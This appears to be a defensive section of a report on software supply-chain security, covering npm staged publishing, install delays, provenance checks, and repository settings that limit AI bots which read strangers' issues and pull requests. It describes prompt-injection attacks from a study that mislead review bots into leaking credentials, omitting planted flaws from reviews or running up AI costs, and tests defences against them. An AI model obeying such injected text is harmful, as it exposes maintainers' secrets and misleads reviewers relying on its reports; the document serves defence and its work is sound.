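npm's optional approval step, called staged publishing, holds a finished package in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. A workflow can add packages to the queue without that factor, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) explains, so projects can keep automating everything up to the final step. GitHub describes the result as "proof of presence", according to The Hacker News (2026).

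Staging addresses one of Linsley's main complaints, that trusted publishing doesn't include a review of each release. If TanStack had required staging, the 84 versions would have waited in the queue, where a maintainer would probably have questioned them. If Cline had required it, a thief with its token could have queued a release but not published it.

GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that from around January 2027, tokens that skip the second factor will be able to queue packages but not publish them. That should block most attacks like the one on Cline. Workflows that use trusted publishing will still be able to publish directly, so attacks like the one on TanStack will remain possible unless the project chooses staging.

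An approval shows that a maintainer was present, not that they inspected the package. right9ctrl and Jia Tan would have approved their own releases. Honest maintainers may also approve a release because the workflow normally works, much as some already approve code because an agent approved it. Approval would be more useful if npm showed the maintainer how the package differed from the previous version and from the source.

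### Waiting before installing

Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the last one.

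pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has had a one-day wait by default since version 11. If no older version fits the request, it installs the new one anyway. Users who set the waiting period themselves get a strict version without that exception.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the sample includes only attacks that somebody noticed and documented, mostly within hours. Waiting a week wouldn't have helped against crossenv, event-stream or xz, which all took longer to discover. Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. At Cline and TanStack, outside researchers and monitoring companies did, so the protection doesn't depend on less careful users installing first. They have much less to find when the code stays inactive outside its target, as in event-stream.

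A wait also delays urgent repairs, which is why Dependabot exempts security fixes from its own.

pnpm also offers a policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one, for example a release without provenance from a project that used to supply it. It would probably have blocked the bad Cline release. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction the policy caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait missed. But the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past it by adding evidence, for instance provenance from a repository they controlled. The policy checks only that provenance exists, not which repository it names.

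The policy also blocks legitimate releases. When it was on, pnpm couldn't install 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages or 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a security fix for an old version of semver, a very widely used package, and a maintainer had published it by hand in 2023. The evidence alone doesn't show whether a maintainer or a thief published such a release.

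### What projects publish and what users check

According to PyPI, more than 50,000 of its projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025. More than 20% of the files uploaded that year came through trusted publishing, and 17% of uploads included an attestation. Projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub component now produce attestations automatically.

On npm, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, counting only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. Across all packages, Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Many packages haven't had a new release since attestations became available. Since July 2025 npm has generated provenance by default for trusted publishing from GitHub and GitLab, so the share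 should rise as active projects publish.

Users check far fewer signatures and attestations than projects publish. pnpm's policy is off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, and more than a third of them exempted some releases. RubyGems checks maintainers' older-style signatures only if the user asks. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) reports that verification is one of the most common sources of trouble in tools like Sigstore. Most people who install a package probably never learn whether it has an attestation.

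A missing attestation doesn't prove an attack. Of 188 packages that had published provenance or an attestation with a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without either. A stricter rule that the signing identity must never change would have raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag. Comparing only the repository and workflow file reduced the share to 13.9%.

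Python's new lock file, which records the exact packages a project uses, can include attestation data. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that this would help users notice a release that wasn't published through the project's usual process. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation could check all the evidence for a package and publish one signed verdict. Users would have much less to check, but they would have to trust that organisation's judgement. TanStack's packages had valid provenance, so the verdict on them would have depended on whether the organisation also checked other evidence.

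## Repository rules for bots that read public contributions

Maintainers can use repository settings to limit the harm a misled bot can do. These settings control who can start the bot, what it reads, which tools and credentials it gets, and what happens to its answer. Nearly every limit also makes the bot less useful, so the right settings depend on the bot's job.

### Defences tested against nine attacks

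Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject to test defences as well as attacks. They ran the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request and five ordinary review tasks five times each under every set-up in the table. The review tasks included spotting a missing test and checking that a fix removes a vulnerability.

| Set-up | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks the bot completed (of 5) |
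|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Advice only, so the bot can't merge | 9 | 4 |
| Repository token kept out of the copied files | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed from the copy | 3 | 4 |
| Low-cost combination of the previous three | 2 | 4 |
| Author filter, so only trusted people's pull requests start the bot | 0 | 4 |
| Low-cost combination plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

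Keeping the repository token out of the copied files takes one line in the workflow and had no downside in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, with or without a bot. Removing tools stopped all the credential thefts, but it also kept the bot from doing the one ordinary task that required running commands. The combination of defenses with little downside still allowed two attacks, one that used a pull request description to get the reviewer to overlook a flaw and one that ran up the AI bill.

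The author filter stopped all nine attacks by itself, and adding the other defences only meant that the bot completed one fewer ordinary task. But every attack came from an outsider, so the filter was bound to do well. It isn't enough on its own, because it wouldn't help against a harmful instruction file that somebody had already merged, or against a trusted person's hijacked account.

Advice-only permissions let the bot comment but not merge. All nine attacks still achieved their original aims, because the bot could still leak credentials and omit planted flaws from its reviews. A person can catch such a flaw by reading the code before merging, but probably won't if they rely on the bot's review.

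With only nine attacks and five tasks, small differences between the rows mean little. All nine attacks worked when there was no defence, so the table shows what each defence can block in this set, but not how often a real attack would succeed.

### Who may start the bot

An author filter barely reduces a bot's usefulness if the bot mainly helps maintainers with their own changes, but it removes much of the benefit of a bot that sorts new issues, because outsiders open many of them. As a compromise, outsiders can submit whatever they like and a maintainer can start the bot with a comment, as at TinyUSB.

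If a bot runs on a schedule, its maintainers have to filter the text it reads, because limiting who can start it doesn't help.

A project with many workflows will eventually have a mistake in one of them. In June, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of central rules that list which people, roles, apps and events can start workflows. GitHub checks the rules before a run begins, so a mistake in a single workflow file matters less. Owners can try the rules in a mode that only records what the rules would have blocked. They can also let someone change code but not start workflows, two permissions that otherwise go together.

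Repositories also need a rule about which other bots can start the maintainer bot. According to Anthropic, other bots can't start Claude Code Action by default. Maintainers can allow particular bots or all of them, but anyone can create a GitHub app, so allowing all bots could let a stranger's bot start the action.

### What the bot reads

GitHub Agentic Workflows can hide text from the model based on who wrote it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust. From highest to lowest, they are merged code and pull requests; content from owners, members and collaborators; content from other contributors; content from accounts with no history; and content from people the project has blocked. Maintainers choose the lowest level that is passed to the model.

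GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, suggests that bots that review or refactor code should see only merged content. That works for a bot that tidies existing code, but one that reviews outsiders' pull requests has to read unmerged content. For labelling bots, the group suggests accepting contributors' issues but excluding accounts with no history. This affects newcomers most, and their first reports may be the ones that most need sorting. A maintainer can let a particular issue through with a label or a thumbs-up.

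The filter depends on the author's standing, so it is only as reliable as the project's judgement of whom to trust. It would have let Jia Tan through as a trusted collaborator at xz. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter would also let through a maintainer's hijacked account, and that it can't yet prevent leaks between repositories. Maintainers can prevent those leaks by letting the bot read only the public repository it works on. With that limit, the bot in the attack that Levi describes in *GitLost* couldn't have exposed an organisation's private repositories.

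GitHub Agentic Workflows also clean the text before the model receives it. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the system shortens very long text, removes control characters, disables mentions of other users and replaces links to sites that aren't on an approved list. This blocks some ways of hiding text or leaking data, but a misleading sentence in plain English still gets through.

Instruction files need separate treatment. Removing Markdown files from a contributor's copy stopped the file attacks in GitInject, but the bot could no longer review documentation properly. During the study, agents also began to take guidance from custom commands and from tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these newer types, but a Markdown filter would miss them. A more durable rule is to take all of the agent's configuration from the default branch and ignore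 any configuration the contributor supplies. The software around the model is the best place to enforce that rule, because its developers know which files it loads.

### Which tools it has and what it may produce

A bot that reviews pull requests often needs only permission to read the change and post comments. Astro's triage bot needs more, because it has to run strangers' code to reproduce their bugs. A project with such a bot can run the code on a machine that holds no secrets and can't write to the repository.

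Limiting network access makes it harder for a misled bot to send data out. GitHub Agentic Workflows allow the model to contact only the sites on a list. Other workflows have no built-in equivalent yet. GitHub is previewing a network firewall for them, but so far it only logs outgoing traffic.

A script can check a model's answer against a list if the answer is a label, but it can't tell whether a comment is true or a code change is harmless. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore check the model's queued requests before a separate job carries them out. Ordinary code can limit the number of changes and remove access tokens. A second model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and if it finds any, the run normally stops before anything changes.

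By default, the second model uses the same AI engine as the first with different instructions, so text that misled the first may also mislead the second. Projects can add conventional security scanners to this step. These are less flexible but don't follow instructions in the text they scan. GitHub says the separation adds one job to each run.

### Credentials, caches and releases

A bot with a read-only token can't change the repository directly, even if an attacker misleads it. But most bots also need an AI service, and the attacker can waste the project's money there without stealing anything. GitHub Agentic Workflows limit each run to $10 by default, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. A hundred runs could still cost $1,000, so a project that lets strangers start the bot also needs to limit the number of runs.

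Some bots act through a GitHub app, which has its own permissions. In October GitHub (2026) added narrower permissions so that apps can ask for less access. An app installed before then may still have more access than it needs.

The build cache is easy to overlook because GitHub grants access to it separately from a workflow's other permissions, which is why a read-only setting didn't protect TanStack. GitHub's June 2026 restriction on the cache didn't cover scheduled runs, so a nightly bot that reads strangers' issues may still be able to write to a cache that a release workflow uses.

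This gap could matter a great deal because most of the bots that Khelifi and colleagues studied ran on a schedule. Those bots used GitHub Agentic Workflows, which isolate the model from the rest of the run. A scheduled bot that calls an AI action directly may not have that protection. GitHub has asked developers for feedback on a setting that would let a project deny a workflow any access to the cache.

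The safest choice is for release workflows not to restore shared caches at all. Each release then takes longer, because the workflow has to download or build everything again. The delay is minor for a project that publishes once a month but more noticeable for one that publishes every night, and Cline's credentials were exposed through its nightly releases.

### Who approves a merge or a release

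A person should approve both the merge and the release when a bot has worked on a stranger's contribution. If a bot adds a commit after the approval, as PyTorch's mergedog can, the project should require another approval. Reviewing takes up some of the time the bot saved, but without it the project would release code that nobody has read.

Workflow files and instruction files need stricter protection than ordinary code because they control what the bot does. GitHub lets a project name the people who must review changes to particular files. This requirement should cover the workflow folder, every instruction file and the list of reviewers itself. During the hackerbot-claw attacks, the attacker tried to change an instruction file at one project and the reviewer list at another. The drawback is that a few people must review even trivial edits to these files.

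The actions a workflow uses can also change. In October GitHub (2026) released lockfiles, which record the exact version of each action and any actions it depends on. The workflow keeps running the recorded code even if someone redirects a version tag, as the attacker did with Trivy's action. Administrators can require lockfiles.

### Redesigning a labelling bot

Wang and colleagues describe a simplified version of the issue-labelling bot from OpenAI's Codex repository. It responds to anyone and applies whatever labels the model returns. Worty and Madder were able to reach the project's npm releases through the labelling bot in that repository, even though such a bot looks low-risk.

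A safer version would still respond to everyone, since a labelling bot that ignored strangers would have far fewer contributions to label. The first job would give the model no tools and only the title, the body and the available labels. The job wouldn't copy the repository, so there would be no contributor's instruction file to load and no saved token to find. The job's token would be read-only, and its only secret would be a key for the AI service with a low spending limit.

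A script would then check the model's answer against a fixed list of allowed labels on the default branch, accept at most three, and discard everything else. It would take the issue number from GitHub, never from the model, which avoids the flaw in Google's example workflow. The list would exclude any label that starts other automation or records a maintainer's decision, such as accepting an issue for work.

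A separate job would apply the labels. On GitHub this job needs permission to write to issues, which also lets it post comments. It should therefore run only the project's own script and receive only the checked labels. Neither job would use the build cache or have access to any secret that the release workflow uses.

With this design, a stranger could still get the wrong label on an issue or use up the bot's budget. They could not affect a release unless they also found a flaw in GitHub or in one of the project's scripts.

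The maintainers would lose some features, because the bot couldn't explain its choice of label, ask for missing details or notice duplicate bug reports. To find duplicates, it would have to read other people's issues, which would expose it to more untrusted text. Someone would also have to update the list of labels whenever the project adds one.

### What platforms provide by default

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available on 28 October 2026, already follow much of this design. As of early 2026, they also ignored pull requests from forks unless the project allowed them, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. But a project can weaken these protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs.

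GitHub has also tightened the rules for all workflows. Since December 2025, privileged pull request runs always use the workflow file from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an outdated file on another branch could still be exploited after maintainers had fixed the one on the default branch. GitHub restricted the fetching of outsiders' code in June 2026, but it warns that the restriction doesn't block code from an unrelated third repository.

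Claude Code Action checks by default whether the person who starts it has write access to the repository. OpenAI's Codex Action has a setting that controls who can start it, but the simplified labelling workflow sets this to everyone.

A safe default doesn't help if the vendor's example turns it off. In the version that Isbarov and colleagues tested, Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the bot and didn't restrict its tools. Anthropic's security guide is more cautious, but maintainers who copy an example may never read it. Google's example for reviewing pull requests was stricter. It kept the repository token out of the copied repository files and allowed only a few commands.

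| | In place by default | Left to the project |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | No outsiders' code in most privileged runs, and no cache writing in runs that outsiders can start | Runs that start from a comment, code from other sources, and the cache in scheduled runs |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A read-only model without secrets, separate jobs for changes, and a $10 limit per run | Custom jobs, direct write permissions, and which authors and repositories the model can read |
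| Claude Code Action | A check for write access, and no starts by other bots | Tools, token permissions and exceptions to the check |
| Codex Action | A sandbox, and a setting for who can start it | Exceptions for outsiders, and checks on the model's answer |

All four leave the project to decide whether a bot's answer can affect a release. A vendor can't easily make that decision, because it depends on how the project's other workflows use labels, caches and branches.

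### Whether a person should approve every run

GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing approval would have stopped every attack they tested, including the one that runs up the bill. Approving the run brings back the whole risk, because approval doesn't sanitise the text or limit what the bot can do, so the maintainer has to recognise the attack before the bot reads it.

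Approving every run removes the benefit of a labelling bot, because a maintainer who has read an issue carefully enough to approve the run could have labelled it in the same time. Approval is much easier to justify for a bot that spends an hour reproducing a bug or writing a fix, since the maintainer spends only a minute reading and these bots usually need the most dangerous tools.

The other objection is that people who approve dozens of runs a day stop reading them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with workflow runs, but it is plausible, since Lamb saw maintainers approve pull requests seemingly because an agent had approved them, and approving a run feels less serious than approving code. However, the approval requirement held at TanStack, where the attack went through a workflow that didn't require approval.

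Asking people to approve fewer requests may help, because they may pay more attention to a few unusual requests than to a constant stream. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes a system that stops only the runs GitHub considers suspicious. In GitHub's Copilot tools for developers, a language model similarly lets clearly safe requests through and refers the rest to the user (GitHub, 2026). But if an attacker makes a harmful request look ordinary, it will go through without anyone seeing it.

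A project can also move the approval later. Rojas reports that GitHub Agentic Workflows can require a reviewer's approval before any job that makes changes. The bot then reads and drafts without waiting, and the maintainer reviews a specific comment or code change, which most people will find easier to judge than whether a stranger's text might mislead a model. Later approval doesn't save the cost of the run, and it is safe only if the model has no access to secrets and no other way to send data out while it works.

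It is probably best to let a tightly limited labelling bot run without approval, and to require approval before starting bots that run strangers' code. For bots that only draft something, approval before publication is enough. This keeps the number of approval requests low, which is the best available protection against maintainers approving them out of habit.

### An owner for each bot and a plan for incidents

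Even good settings require upkeep, so each bot needs a named owner who knows what it is for, reviews its permissions, reads its logs from time to time and can switch it off. Small projects may find this excessive, but a bot that nobody is willing to own is a good candidate for removal.

The owner's jobs include installing security updates. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports that Anthropic rated a group of flaws in its action at 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers had exploited some variants before the public knew about them. Lockfiles make installing updates more important, because a workflow that always runs a recorded version keeps that version's flaws. GitHub's Dependabot can propose an update to the action and the lockfile together, but somebody still has to merge it.

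The project also needs a private way to report security problems, and at least two people should read the messages. Cline had such a channel, but Khan got no useful answer until he went public. If the bot was the way in, acting on his report before the theft would probably have prevented the unauthorised release. Reading every message is a lot of work for projects that receive many worthless AI-written reports. A short, fixed form may make the important ones easier to recognise.

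Maintainers should practise replacing their credentials before they have to do it in a hurry. At Cline someone deleted the wrong token, and Aqua didn't replace all of Trivy's credentials at once. A rehearsal starts with a list of every credential, the workflows that use it and the people who can revoke it. After replacing a credential, the maintainers should check that the old one no longer works, which would have caught Cline's mistake.

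In a real incident, the project should first switch off the bot and any workflow that shares a cache or secrets with it. It can then delete the caches and, after that, replace the credentials. If it replaced the credentials first, a tampered cache could expose the new ones too. The maintainers also have to compare recent releases with the source, since the attacker may have published a malicious release before anyone noticed.

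GitHub has made parts of this easier. It says that in March 2026 it extended its revocation service for leaked credentials to the tokens that apps use. In June it added a tool that revokes all of a user's credentials at once, though only for enterprises. npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or signs in with a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react. A project that uses trusted publishing and has deleted its old tokens also has fewer credentials to replace.

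### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these practices legal duties for organisations that supply software in the EU. It applies to manufacturers, which place products on the market commercially, and to a new category called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives lasting support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. Volunteers who don't make money from their project normally belong to neither group.

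Manufacturers have to take care that the components they use, including open-source ones, don't make their products insecure. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they have to tell whoever maintains it. They also need a contact address for security reports and a policy for handling them.

The most urgent duty is to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company that has never practised its response will find the first deadline hard to meet. An incident can count as severe if it could put malicious code into a product, so a bot compromise that led to a harmful release would probably qualify. These reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December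 2027.

Stewards have lighter duties. They must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must report exploited vulnerabilities if they help develop the software, and severe incidents if these affect development systems they provide. If an attacker gets through a bot into a build service that a foundation runs for its projects, the foundation may therefore have to report the incident. The Act exempts stewards from fines.

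The Act thus puts most of the responsibility on companies that profit from the software, although the bots often belong to volunteers. A manufacturer can ask a volunteer project who owns its bot and what the bot can reach, but the Act doesn't oblige the project to answer. Companies that need those answers may have to pay someone to get them.
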